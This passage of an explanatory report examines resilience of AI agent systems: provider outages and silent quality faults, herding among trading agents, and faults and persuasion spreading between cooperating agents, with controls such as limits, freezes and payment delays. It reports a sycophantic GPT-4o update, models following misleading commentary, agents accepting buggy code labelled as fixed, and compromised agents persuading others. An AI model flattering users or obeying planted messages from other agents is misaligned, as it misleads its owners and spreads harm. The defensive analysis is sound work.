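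More generally, suppose a provider with a share s of the work stops. The others normally carry 1 − s, and they can take over the rest only if they were using no more than 1 − s of their capacity. At 70% utilization, this market can just survive the loss of B, but not of A. The larger the biggest provider is, the more spare capacity its competitors must keep to cover its loss.

The calculation assumes that A's customers spread across B and C according to their spare capacity. If they have all named B as their backup, B faces 80 units of work with a capacity of 42.9, while C's spare capacity goes unused. B may then start failing its own customers too. Google describes a cluster of machines that handles 1,000 requests a second until a neighbouring cluster fails and the load rises to 1,200. Its machines run out of resources and crash, and the cluster then handles far fewer than 1,000. A rush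 like this may have affected ChatGPT on 3 September.

An overloaded service can also stay down after demand has eased. In another of Google's examples, a service that runs well at 10,000 requests a second starts crashing at 11,000. Cutting the load to 9,000 doesn't fix it, because most of its machines are down and each one that restarts is immediately overloaded. If only a tenth of the machines are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000 for the service to recover.

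A customer can look up the limit on its own account, though not how busy the provider is. Providers often raise that limit as a customer spends more, so an unused emergency account may allow very little. A contract for reserved capacity is safer. The firm should also rank its work in advance. If the backup can take only 21 of every 50 orders, the pet-shop chain might send medicines and special diets first and hold back the toys.

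### Faults that leave the service running

In August and September 2025, three bugs at Anthropic made Claude's responses worse while the service stayed up. The first, which began on 5 August, initially sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made this more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users got poor responses repeatedly. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English responses, and the third sometimes discarded the most probable next word.

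Anthropic deployed its fix for the misrouting on 4 September, a month after the misrouting began. The company's tests had missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Early complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms. In this case, a second copy of the model on another platform would have helped. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, and the other two bugs didn't affect either platform.

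OpenAI had a different kind of silent failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update did well in the company's tests and that the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It finished the rollout on 25 April and on 28 April began a withdrawal that took about 24 hours. If a purchasing agent changed in this way, it might approve whatever the person asking seemed to want, and its logs would look normal.

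In both cases, users' reactions helped expose the fault. Agents that deal mostly with other software have few users to complain, so their owners need to look for such faults deliberately. One method is the known-answer check: the pet-shop chain could add 100 old orders to the agent's queue each day, marked so that no money moves, and compare the agent's decisions with the known correct ones.

Suppose the agent normally gets one of the 100 check orders wrong each day, and a tenth of misrouted requests lead to a wrong decision. When 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the check finds one extra error every 12 days or so, which nobody would notice. If 16% of requests were misrouted all week, that week's errors would rise from 7 to about 18. The check orders should use the same account, region and prompt as real ones. Each should also start a new session, because otherwise they may all keep going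 to a healthy server. Anthropic announced that it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems, but its postmortem gives no results from them.

Known-answer checks find only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to test for, and OpenAI had not tested for sycophancy. Comparing the main agent with a different model can catch other kinds. The chain gives the backup a sample of live orders without letting it act on them, and counts how often the two agents disagree. This needs no prepared answers, so the sample can be much larger. Two agents that each err on 1% of orders, with a tenth of those errors shared, disagree on about 1.8% of orders. If the main agent's error rate triples, disagreement rises to about 3.8%.

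A jump in disagreement shows that one of the agents has changed, and the known-answer orders can help show which. Neither method catches a false price that both agents read from the same feed. When a check finds a fault, staff need to review every decision since the last clean result, so a firm that checks weekly may have a week of payments to go through.

### Drills

Brooker writes that firms typically spend at least as much on making sure a backup works and has enough capacity as on building it. A sensible programme starts with a small drill, in which the chain blocks the main model for an hour on a quiet morning, with everyone warned. Later drills happen without warning, at the busiest time, and while payments are in progress. At least one drill should also disable the login service, since staff may need it to start the backup.

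The backup should then carry the full load for a whole day. Handling a tenth of the orders every day shows that it works, but not that its account limit is high enough for all of them. AWS's *REL11-BP02 Fail over to healthy resources* advises monitoring the backup's health during the switch, along with the progress of the switch and the recovery of the business process. Monitoring the business process matters because the backup can look healthy while suppliers are receiving no orders.

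The chain should practise returning to the main agent in a separate drill. Slater-Robins (2026), in *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, notes that firms must work out how to tell whether a recovered AI service is fit to use again and how to cope with parts they can't restore themselves. The chain can't repair a provider's model, but it can practise restoring its own prompts, settings and stored documents. The returning agent should first pass the known-answer checks, then take a tenth of the orders, and then the rest. Until the backup's unfinished orders are closed, neither agent should be able to place an order that the other has already started.

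Staff need practice too. If agents make 2,000 payments a day and a person needs two minutes for each, processing them by hand takes about 67 hours, or a day's work for roughly nine people. A firm that has kept three clerks can process about a third of the payments, provided the clerks still know how. Someone who has spent two years approving an agent's drafts may be out of practice at finding a supplier or spotting a forged letterhead, and a newer colleague may never have learned.

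Each clerk could handle a few live orders from start to finish every month, without seeing the agent's decisions. This would keep their skills up and supply new cases for the known-answer checks. Clerks should also sometimes work without the agent's usual tools, using a printed list of suppliers' telephone numbers. If they can no longer do the job fast enough, the firm should stop counting them as a fallback for it, and either train them or plan for a safe stop.

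When a large provider fails, many firms switch to their fallbacks at once. One firm's drill can't recreate that rush, because everyone else's agents are still running normally. Testing for it requires an exercise across a whole sector.

### What counts as a pass

The firm should set the pass marks before the drill, or it will be tempted to accept whatever happens. These marks would be reasonable for the pet-shop chain.

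| What to measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Time until essential orders resume | One day at most, since the shops can wait two |
| Payments made twice or not at all | None, according to the bank's records |
| Errors on known-answer orders | No more than one percentage point above the main agent's rate |
| Busiest hour | The backup completes every essential order, and retries stay within the budget |
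| Records | Every open order continues with the right details, and none from another order |
| Work by hand | Staff complete their share of essential orders, with no more errors than before the agents took over |
| Return to the main agent | The same marks again, with no order placed by both agents |

The backup fails the drill if it causes a double payment, however quickly it started. A shortage of capacity is less serious, because the backup can still pass on a shorter list of tasks if the rest can wait.

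A drill also needs enough cases. If it interrupts 20 payments and none goes out twice, the true rate of double payment could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. After 300 interrupted payments without a duplicate, it is at most about 1%. Few firms would interrupt 300 real payments, but the chain can run most of the cases in the test systems that many payment companies provide, where no money moves. A pass applies only to the versions tested, so the chain should repeat the affected drills after any change of model, prompt or bank.

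## Limiting herding among agents in markets

A fallback takes over when an agent stops or malfunctions, but a market can crash while every agent is working as intended. Agents that read similar signals place similar orders. These orders move the price, and agents that treat the new price as a signal place more of the same orders.

Suppose sixty investors each have an agent that manages 100 shares in the same company. The shares trade at £100, and every 1,000 shares sold lower the price by £1. Each investor has told their agent to sell if the loss reaches a certain size, and these sizes vary. Then the company publishes slightly disappointing sales figures.

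| Round | What prompts the selling | Agents selling | Shares sold | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sales figures | 10 | 1,000 | £99.00 |
| 2 | A fall of at least 1% | 15 | 1,500 | £97.50 |
| 3 | A fall of at least 2% | 20 | 2,000 | £95.50 |
| 4 | A fall of at least 4% | 15 | 1,500 | £94.00 |

The sales figures account for £1 of the fall, and the agents' reactions to the price account for the other £5. No agent malfunctioned, and each followed a reasonable instruction.

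How far the price falls depends on how much further selling each £1 drop triggers. If agents sell another 900 shares in response, the price falls by a further 90p, then 81p, and so on, for a total of £10 including the first £1. In general, if each £1 drop causes a further drop of g pounds, the total fall is 1/(1 − g) times the initial one. Once g reaches 1, the selling continues until the agents run out of shares. Buyers reduce g. In the example above, if bargain hunters buy 400 shares for every £1 drop, g falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the total fall shrinks from £10 to £2.

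### Two crashes before language models

In August 2007, several quantitative funds, which choose shares with statistical models, lost more in a few days than they had thought possible. These funds bought the shares their models favoured and bet against an equal value of others, so that movements in the whole market would cancel out. They lost heavily on 7 and 8 August even though the market hardly moved. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, suggest that at least one large fund had to close its positions quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Its sales pushed down the shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases pushed up the shares they had bet against. Those funds then cut their own positions, which pushed prices further in the same directions.

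Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same type, which buys the previous day's losers and bets against its winners. It lost 6.85% from 7 to 9 August and regained 5.92% on 10 August. The quick rebound suggests that hurried selling, rather than bad news about the companies, had moved the prices. Borrowing magnified the losses. By Khandani and Lo's formula, a fund with eight dollars of positions for every dollar of its own capital would have lost about 27% in those three days. Newspapers reported that funds had lost 5% to 30% for the month to date. Funds that had cut their positions missed part of the rebound.

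In a follow-up study, Khandani and Lo (2008) examined records of individual trades. They found signs that market-makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell at any time, began withdrawing money on 8 August, which left fewer buyers to slow the fall. They call this explanation tentative because the evidence is indirect. The funds also lacked information at the time, since few of them knew how many rivals held the same shares.

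The US stock market crash of 6 May 2010 took minutes. According to a report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a large investor started an automated programme to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The programme aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within seconds, bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Their trading raised the volume without adding lasting buyers, so the programme sold faster.

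The 2010 crash briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. Software can therefore take part in a crash while behaving normally, so testing each program on an ordinary day may not reveal the danger. Neither the 2007 losses nor the 2010 crash involved language models.

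### AI traders in a simulated market

Language models can make prices more accurate or much less accurate, depending on what they read. After a panel experiment that compared models' trades in separate scenarios, Ross and colleagues also placed models in a simulated market with a single asset. The asset's true value started at $100, rose to $120 a third of the way through the 100 rounds and fell to $90 two thirds of the way through. The AI traders saw recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and a rough estimate of the true value. They traded alongside noise traders, which are programs that buy and sell at random. All the AI traders in a simulation ran on the same model: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

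When the information was sound, adding AI traders steadily reduced the gap between the price and the true value. In markets with no noise traders, the remaining gap was about $1.33 for Gemini, $1.69 for Haiku and $2.10 for Sonnet. Gemini did best because it placed the largest orders for a given gap. The agents' similarity helped here because they all pushed the price in the right direction.

Each agent then received eight pieces of market commentary per round. When the commentary was generic and mixed, markets with AI traders still priced the asset more accurately than markets of noise traders alone. In the other condition, all eight pieces said that the estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower one. Pricing error then rose with the share of AI traders, reaching five to seven times the level in a market of noise traders alone. The share of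 orders that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100% for all three models with mixed commentary to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

This effect is so large that it is unlikely to be chance, even though the researchers ran each condition only three times with commentary and five times without. It is much less certain how often this would happen in a real market. Real commentary is seldom unanimous and rarely comes with instructions to ignore a correct valuation, so the experiment partly measures obedience. Sonnet may have done worst because it follows instructions most closely. The researchers did not test intermediate cases, such as six misleading articles out of eight. Their market also had only one asset and no humans to buy when the price fell too far.

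### Do language models follow the crowd?

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) reports less herding among language models than among people. It repeats an experiment in which 32 finance professionals traded a single asset. The asset was always worth either 0 or 100 in one version, and had an 85% chance of keeping its starting value of 50 in another. Each informed trader received a private hint that was right 70% of the time, saw the earlier trades, and chose whether to buy, sell or wait. Depending on the version, four language models acted on their own hints in 61% to 97% of decisions on average, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models made the same trade regardless of the hint in at most 9% of decisions, and those trades went against the crowd.

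One reason is that the models mostly ignored the other traders, even when they could have learned from them. In one case, several purchases had raised the price to 62. A model with a negative hint valued the asset at 30 and chose to sell. The earlier purchases implied a value of 83 even with a negative hint, so the model should have bought. Hansen and Lee (2026) ran a version of the study in which they prompted the models to make the most profitable decision, and the models then followed the crowd in 47% of decisions. Investment firms will probably give their agents similar guidance, so the original result may be a poor guide to how those agents will behave.

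Hansen and Lee's findings are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues because the experiments test different things. Hansen and Lee gave each informed agent a separate hint, and they count a trader as herding only if it disregards its own information to follow others. Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same commentary. An agent that never copies anyone will still sell along with the rest if they have all read the same false article. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports a similar combination. Its AI traders usually kept prices close to the true value but ended with more similar portfolios than people do.

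In prediction markets, where traders bet on the answer to a question, similarity among traders can cancel the benefit of having many of them. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small Llama model bet on quiz questions with two possible answers. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten traders equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Increasing the number of traders to forty did not help.

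Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a stage of training that steers a model towards answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the error correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. All the models were fairly small and old by 2026 standards, and the quiz was designed around common misconceptions, which may have inflated the correlations.

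*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, found no study that had applied the standard measures of herding to live agent trading. Herding would do the most damage when a market is under stress, but researchers have not tested whether agents rely more on the crowd at those times, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026).

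### Different models, data and objectives

Wang and Saxena (2026) ran the most detailed test of countermeasures in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. They first recorded how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash responded to various price movements, with and without a fake headline about an investigation into the company. With the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini always sold, and Luna sold 77% of the time. Nearly every sale covered the agent's whole holding. Without the headline, Luna didn't trade, DeepSeek often sold after large falls if it was already losing money, and Gemini sometimes bought.

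Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in one stock by agents that followed these patterns. The agents decided every four minutes, each starting at a different moment, while other traders bought whenever the price fell below the true value. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the headline made the price fall by at least 5% in 92% of runs. With a mix of all three models, the price fell that far just as often, because all three react to such a headline in much the same way.

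Mixing models helped more in a scenario where a large seller who was not using an agent caused a crash like the one in 2010. The price fell 9.2% without any agents, 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents and 12.8% with 400 agents of mixed models. Mixing helped because Luna did not sell in response to falling prices.

Begin and colleagues also recommend mixing models, and found an error correlation of about 0.40 between models from different families. At that correlation, they equate ten traders with about 2.2 independent ones, but this requires every trader's model to come from a different family. If five traders use one model and five use another, 20 of the 45 pairs of traders use the same model. If the errors of those pairs have a correlation of 0.70, the ten traders are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

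In ordinary times, a mix of models costs more to test than a single model, and some of the models will be less accurate than the best one available. The mix may also correct a mispriced asset more slowly than a group of agents that all correctly buy at once. Diversity can also make a market less stable. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports that models behave very differently from one another in a laboratory asset market, and suggests that markets in earlier experiments may have looked calm because their agents were too alike.

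Giving agents different objectives has a similar drawback. Wang and Saxena assigned each agent one of five investor types, such as a long-term saver or a day trader. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the share of runs in which the headline caused a crash fell from 92% to 4%, although it still caused one in every run with 400 agents. But one of the five types was a momentum trader, who sells when prices fall, so 400 Luna agents, which had previously ignored price movements, deepened the 2010-style crash from 9.2% to 12.7%. A falling market needs agents that buy, so a firm should choose deliberately how its agents differ.

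Separate data is the most direct protection against false news. When every agent had to find a second source before acting, the fake headline had no effect. But the rule delays reactions to true news, and faster competitors may already have sold by then. It also fails if the second source has copied the first. When such copying misled half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. A second source also does not prevent agents' sales triggered by falling prices.

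### Varied timing and limits on orders

Orders do less harm when they arrive gradually, because buyers have time to respond. When Wang and Saxena gave 400 agents decision intervals ranging from one to ten minutes, the share of runs with a headline crash fell from 100% to 13%. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders prevented crashes with 200 agents. But 600 agents with varied intervals still crashed the market in 97% of runs, and 400 agents with split orders did so every time.

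Waiting costs money when the news is true, because the last part of a sale gets the lowest price, so each investor has a reason to skip the delay and let others wait. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a firm facing a possible crisis does best to predict what the majority will do and do it first. If enough firms shorten their delays, everyone is worse off. When Wang and Saxena had 400 DeepSeek agents decide every minute instead of every four, the 2010-style crash deepened from 17.3% to 35.9%.

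Human approval also slows orders down. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) expects most financial agents to work under supervision in the near term. Supervision would weaken the loop if supervisors take time to think and don't all approve sales for the same reason.

A rate limit caps how much an agent may sell in a given time. The cap needs to be fixed, or at least not rise during a panic. The selling programme of 6 May 2010 had a limit of sorts, 9% of recent trading volume, but frantic trading raised that volume and therefore the limit. A fixed cap avoids this problem, though in ordinary times it delays investors who have good reason to make a large trade.

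Limits on positions and losses can work well if they stop an agent from trading. Wang and Saxena capped each agent's holding at 300 shares and halted any agent that had lost more than 3% of a full position. With these limits, the agents no longer deepened the fall in the 2010-style crash. The cap had a drawback in calm hours, because agents that already held 300 shares could not buy more. Raising it to 600 removed this drawback with almost no loss of protection. A tight cap could also do harm in a crash by blocking agents that would otherwise buy.

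Stop-loss orders, which automatically sell once the price falls to a chosen level, are much more dangerous when many agents use them. With stop-losses at 3%, the price more than halved in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits, as in the example of the sixty investors. Khandani and Lo name stop-loss policies among the likely causes of the losses in 2007. A stop-loss may protect one investor in a calm market, but an agent that shares a market with many similar agents should stop trading at its loss limit and let a person decide whether to sell.

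Ordinary software outside the model should enforce these limits. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) suggests that regulators could require calming instructions in agents' prompts, but a model may ignore an instruction or follow a conflicting one. Wang and Saxena examined seven published trading-agent programs and found that none enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. These were academic projects, and commercial products may have better controls.

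### Freezes and trading halts

A freeze stops a firm's agents from placing new orders, while a trading halt stops everyone from trading. Wang and Saxena tested a ten-minute freeze that begins when the price falls by more than three times its usual variation within one minute. It acts without querying the language model, which would take too long to respond. They also modelled the rule that US exchanges use to pause trading in large stocks. It keeps the price within 5% of its average over the past five minutes, and stops trading for five minutes if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds.

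The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Measure | After a fake headline | In a 2010-style crash |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Second source required | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Position and loss limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Freeze, limits and second source | 0.1% | 9.2% |

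The fake headline never triggered the exchange's trading pause. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price and the gap between them stayed within 5%. A market with a working halt rule can therefore still crash if the price falls slowly enough. In the 2010-style crash, trading paused about twice per run, which reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

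Even a short trading halt can help if it comes at the right moment. On 6 May 2010, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the S&P 500 contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The pause gave buyers time to return and interrupted high-frequency traders who were trading contracts with one another.

Freezes disrupt calm trading more than the table suggests. In a calm hour, the agents' own trades triggered an average of 0.6 freezes with DeepSeek and 2.4 with Gemini. Each freeze lasts ten minutes, so the Gemini agents would be unable to place new orders for about 24 minutes of an average calm hour. Loosening the threshold to five times the usual variation cuts the frozen time to about 15 minutes for Gemini and two for DeepSeek. Combined with the position and loss limits, the looser threshold still kept the deepest fall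 within 1.5 percentage points of the level without agents. A firm can run the same test on its own agents' past trades before choosing a threshold.

When the stock's true value dropped by 8% in the simulation, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value under the freeze and the limits, so the freeze did not trap investors in an overpriced stock, as they might fear. Without these controls, agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners ended up worse off than if they had kept their shares.

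A halt can backfire if traders see it coming. Suppose trading stops for the day once a stock falls 7%, and the stock is already down 6%. An investor who may need cash tomorrow has a strong reason to sell now, and such sales help trigger the halt. Danielsson warns that interactions between AI traders and trading halts can amplify a disruption. Wang and Saxena's results can't show how serious this would be, because their agents follow reactions that were recorded in advance and don't account for halts. A more realistic test would give the agents the halt rules and let them plan accordingly.

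Freezing agents also stops any that would buy. In the simulation, separate traders kept buying throughout a freeze, which helps to explain why the price recovered so well. If agents one day do most of the buying, a freeze could remove buyers when they are needed, as happened when market-makers withdrew in August 2007. A firm could instead block only orders that would add to the fall and let its agents keep buying within their limits. The firm could lose money if the price keeps falling, so the limits need to be small enough for it to bear the loss.

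### Outside financial markets

Ross and colleagues extend their argument to medical billing, though only in theory. A hospital's agents might learn to describe treatment in ways that bring higher payments, while insurers' agents learn to reject more claims. If the hospitals' agents share a tendency, their excess claims add up instead of cancelling out, and the same goes for the insurers' refusals. Each side also adapts to the other, so inflated bills and wrongful refusals could both rise even as every agent scores better on its own tests.

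Ross and colleagues leave open whether the same dynamics occur in other fields. The forty hardware shops that order tarpaulins after a storm warning could set off a similar loop, but unlike in share trading, deliveries take days, shops can't easily resell surplus stock, and a wholesaler can ration its customers. The percentages from simulated stock markets therefore don't apply to procurement, pricing or logistics. To estimate its own risk, a wholesaler could replay a past shortage with its customers' agents, or with simulated ones, and count how many orders respond to the weather and how many to the rising price.

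## Stopping a fault from spreading between agents

Agents in a market affect one another through prices. Agents that work together can also pass faults on directly, in the messages, files and orders they exchange. These faults need different defences from a shock that hits every agent at once. A false price in a shared feed reaches every agent that reads the feed, even if those agents never communicate. The wholesaler's error of listing a box of a hundred gloves as a single glove starts in one place and reaches the transport and payment agents only through the hospital's order. Guarding a link between agents can therefore stop the glove error from spreading, but not the false price.

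*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve researchers writing in their own names, analyses both kinds of fault mathematically. Its numbers were chosen to show how the formulas behave, not estimated from real deployments. The paper also warns that investigators can't tell from total losses alone whether a shared shock or a spreading fault caused them. They need logs that show which agent went wrong first.

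### The spreading threshold

Suppose each faulty agent corrupts 1.2 others on average before someone repairs it. Those 1.2 agents then corrupt 1.44 more, and the fault reaches more agents in each round. If each faulty agent corrupts only 0.8 others, each round is smaller than the last.

| Rounds of spread | Total faulty agents, if each corrupts 0.8 | Total faulty agents, if each corrupts 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
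| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 32 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 225 |

If each faulty agent corrupts an average of 0.8 others, a fault that starts in one agent affects an average of at most 1/(1 − 0.8), or five, agents in total, however many there are to corrupt. If the average is above the threshold of 1, at 1.2 for example, the fault can keep growing until most of the agents it reaches are already faulty.

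The average number of recipients that pass on an agent's error is the number of agents it sends work to, multiplied by the chance that a recipient accepts the error and passes it on. With six recipients and a 20% chance, it is 1.2. Any of three changes would reduce it to 0.8: cutting the recipients to four, adding a check that catches a third of the errors, or moving a third of the recipients to a model that the fault doesn't affect. All three together would reduce it to about 0.36, if their effects are independent. Changing models is the least dependable of the three, because models from different companies share many of their mistakes.

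Nagaraj and Lee's version of this result also gives the size of an outbreak. In a large network with random links, a fault that takes off reaches a share S of all agents, where β is the average number that each faulty agent corrupts:

S = 1 − e^(−βS)

This gives 31% of the agents when β is 1.2 and 80% when it is 2. In the same model, S is also the chance that a fault starting in a random agent spreads widely, so when β is 1.2, about two in three faults die out by chance. A firm may therefore see several small incidents and wrongly conclude that its network is safe.

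The exact threshold depends on the assumption of random links, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge. Suppose 99 agents exchange messages only with one coordinator. The average agent has about two contacts, so at a 20% chance per contact, a faulty agent would corrupt 0.4 others on average, which looks safe. But a faulty coordinator would corrupt about 20. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found in experiments that errors quickly reached nearly every agent in highly connected groups and in groups with a hub, and built up more slowly in decentralised ones. A firm should therefore calculate this number for its busiest agents as well as the average.

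Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, tested the effect of extra links among six copies of grok-4.3. Over 36 invented tasks, they planted a false claim in one copy and counted how many of its neighbours accepted it. On average, 0.67 neighbours accepted the claim when the copy had two, 1.33 when it had four, and 1.67 when it had five. The share that accepted was always a third, so the increase came entirely from the number of neighbours.

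The experiment's design determined that share. Each copy saw a reliability score for its own source and a score of 0.80 for the false report, and it followed the higher score every time. Two of the six possible scores for its own source were below 0.80. The experiment confirms that more links spread more errors when the chance of an error crossing each link is constant, but it doesn't show how readily agents accept false reports in real work. The chance per link may also fall as links are added. Niu and colleagues prove that if each sender divides a fixed amount of communication among its recipients, adding recipients does not change the threshold.

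### Groups with a faulty member

How agents are arranged affects how much harm one faulty agent does. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six systems, without telling the other agents. The tasks were programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging other models' answers.

| Arrangement | How the agents communicate | Fall in performance |
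|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Some agents discuss the work under a higher-level agent | 5.5% |
| Flat | All agents discuss the work with one another | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to the higher-level agent, which sees several answers to the same task and can reject a bad one. Redundancy may therefore explain the result as much as hierarchy does. The study tested only two systems of each type. The hierarchy's lead may be exaggerated because one linear and one flat system did only programming, the task that errors damaged most.

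One linear system, in which an analyst, a coder and a tester wrote programs, scored 76.2 out of 100 normally and 43.3 with a faulty coder. Telling every agent to challenge the work it received, and adding an inspector to correct messages between agents, raised the score to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. This is probably a best case, because most of the errors were planted and the models could recognise them, whereas an inspector might share the other agents' natural mistakes. The agents were also better at catching syntax errors than code that ran but did the wrong thing.

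The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are old models, but newer work also finds that the arrangement of agents matters. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) studied faults in the communication between agents. Across 1,408 cases, switching to a flat arrangement recovered 19.3% to 27.0% of the failures, while switching the language model recovered only 0.2% to 4.5%. In Huang and colleagues' tests, however, a flat arrangement did worse than a hierarchy. The two results are compatible, because a lost or garbled message is a different problem from an agent that keeps producing errors. A firm should test its arrangement against both problems.

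*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) shows mathematically that the damage from an error depends on where it enters and whose output the system uses, as well as on the links between agents. Huang and colleagues found that a faulty agent did more harm when it assigned tasks than when it carried them out, but the differences were only four or five points on 164 programming problems and could be due to chance.

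### Separate groups and suspicious messages

Segmentation limits the damage even when the spreading figure stays above 1. If that figure is 2, a fault that doesn't die out early reaches 80% of a large network. Dividing the network into four isolated groups of equal size confines the fault to one group, so it reaches 20% of all agents. With sixteen groups, it reaches 5%. The fault still reaches 80% of the agents in the affected group, but the other groups keep working.

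The pet-shop chain could divide its purchasing agents by region, so that a fault in the north can't reach the south. The groups couldn't share logins, working memory or a coordinator, because a fault could spread through any of these. Nagaraj and Lee also assume in their calculation that the fault starts in one place. An attacker who can enter all four groups gets the same 80% as before.

Isolation also has to cover conversations between agents, because a malicious instruction can spread without anyone breaking into a system. A compromised agent gives another a plausible reason to act, and the second agent does so with its own legitimate permissions. Niu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, Agent Smith, in which harmful behaviour spread between agents through random one-to-one exchanges.

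In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, each compromised agent corrupts an average of 0.8 others through shared logins and tools, which looks safe because it is below 1. But each also persuades 0.4 others, which brings the total to 1.2, and an outbreak reaches 31% of the agents. Adding the two figures is correct only if a persuaded agent also starts spreading the technical fault. If it can spread only the persuasive message, the larger figure determines whether the outbreak grows, and at 0.8 it stays small. Nobody has measured either figure in a real economy, so using the total is the cautious choice.

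Using different models may help less against persuasion than against technical attacks. An attacker writes a technical exploit for particular software, but any model doing a given task may accept a request that seems plausible for that task. Huang and colleagues found that agents accepted faulty code after someone simply added a comment saying the bug had been corrected.

An agent should treat a message from another agent as information to check, never as an order from its owner. Ordinary software can label where each message came from and make sure that a request doesn't carry the sender's permissions. Where possible, agents should exchange forms with fixed fields, such as an item code, a quantity and a price, because these leave less room for persuasion than free text. A form can still contain a wrong value, so the receiving agent should also check the values against its own records. For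 example, a hospital that normally buys 50 boxes of gloves should query an order for 5,000.

### Permissions, limits and delays

A fault that gets through does less harm if the agent has few permissions. The pet-shop chain's purchasing agent needs to draft orders from approved suppliers, but not to add suppliers, change bank details or send money. Software outside the model should enforce these limits. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that safeguards inside AI models will prove inadequate as agents gain more autonomy and access.

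Limits on the value and number of actions reduce the damage an agent can do within its permissions. If gloves cost £5 a box, the hospital's usual order costs £250 and the mistaken one £25,000. A cap of £1,000 per order would block the mistake. The hospital also needs a daily cap, or a faulty agent could place 25 orders of £1,000 each. When many agents share a fault, the group needs its own limit as well, because forty agents that may each spend £5,000 a day can together lose £200,000 in a day.

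Some actions can't be undone, and Nagaraj and Lee argue that no amount of monitoring reduces the risk of these. If irreversible disasters happen at an average rate of Λ a year, the chance of at least one in T years is

1 − e^(−ΛT)

If the act happens once every 50 years on average, the chance of it happening within a decade is about 18%. Adding monitors doesn't change that chance, because a monitor detects the act only once it is complete. The only way to lower the risk is to remove the agent's ability to take the action.

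The mathematics is sound, but it depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the act takes no time. Nagaraj and Lee agree that their result no longer holds if a payment waits before becoming final, which lets a monitor catch it. They class a mandatory delay as prevention, so their conclusion leaves more room for monitoring than it first appears to. The second assumption is that a monitor cannot change the rate of disasters. In practice, an agent may behave oddly for an hour before making an irreversible mistake, and a monitor that suspends it in that hour prevents the mistake.

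The formula also gives only the chance of at least one disaster, not the amount of damage. If a fault makes 500 agents each make one payment to a thief over an afternoon, an alarm after the tenth payment can't recover the first ten but can stop the other 490.

A delay has to be longer than the time it takes to detect a problem and react to it. If a monitor checks pending payments once an hour and a clerk needs 20 minutes to block one, a payment that arrives just after a check waits almost an hour for the next. The chain should therefore hold payments for at least 80 minutes, and longer if one check may miss the problem. If a payment can't be reversed, as is usual with cryptocurrency transfers, the delay has to come before the agent sends it.

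### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

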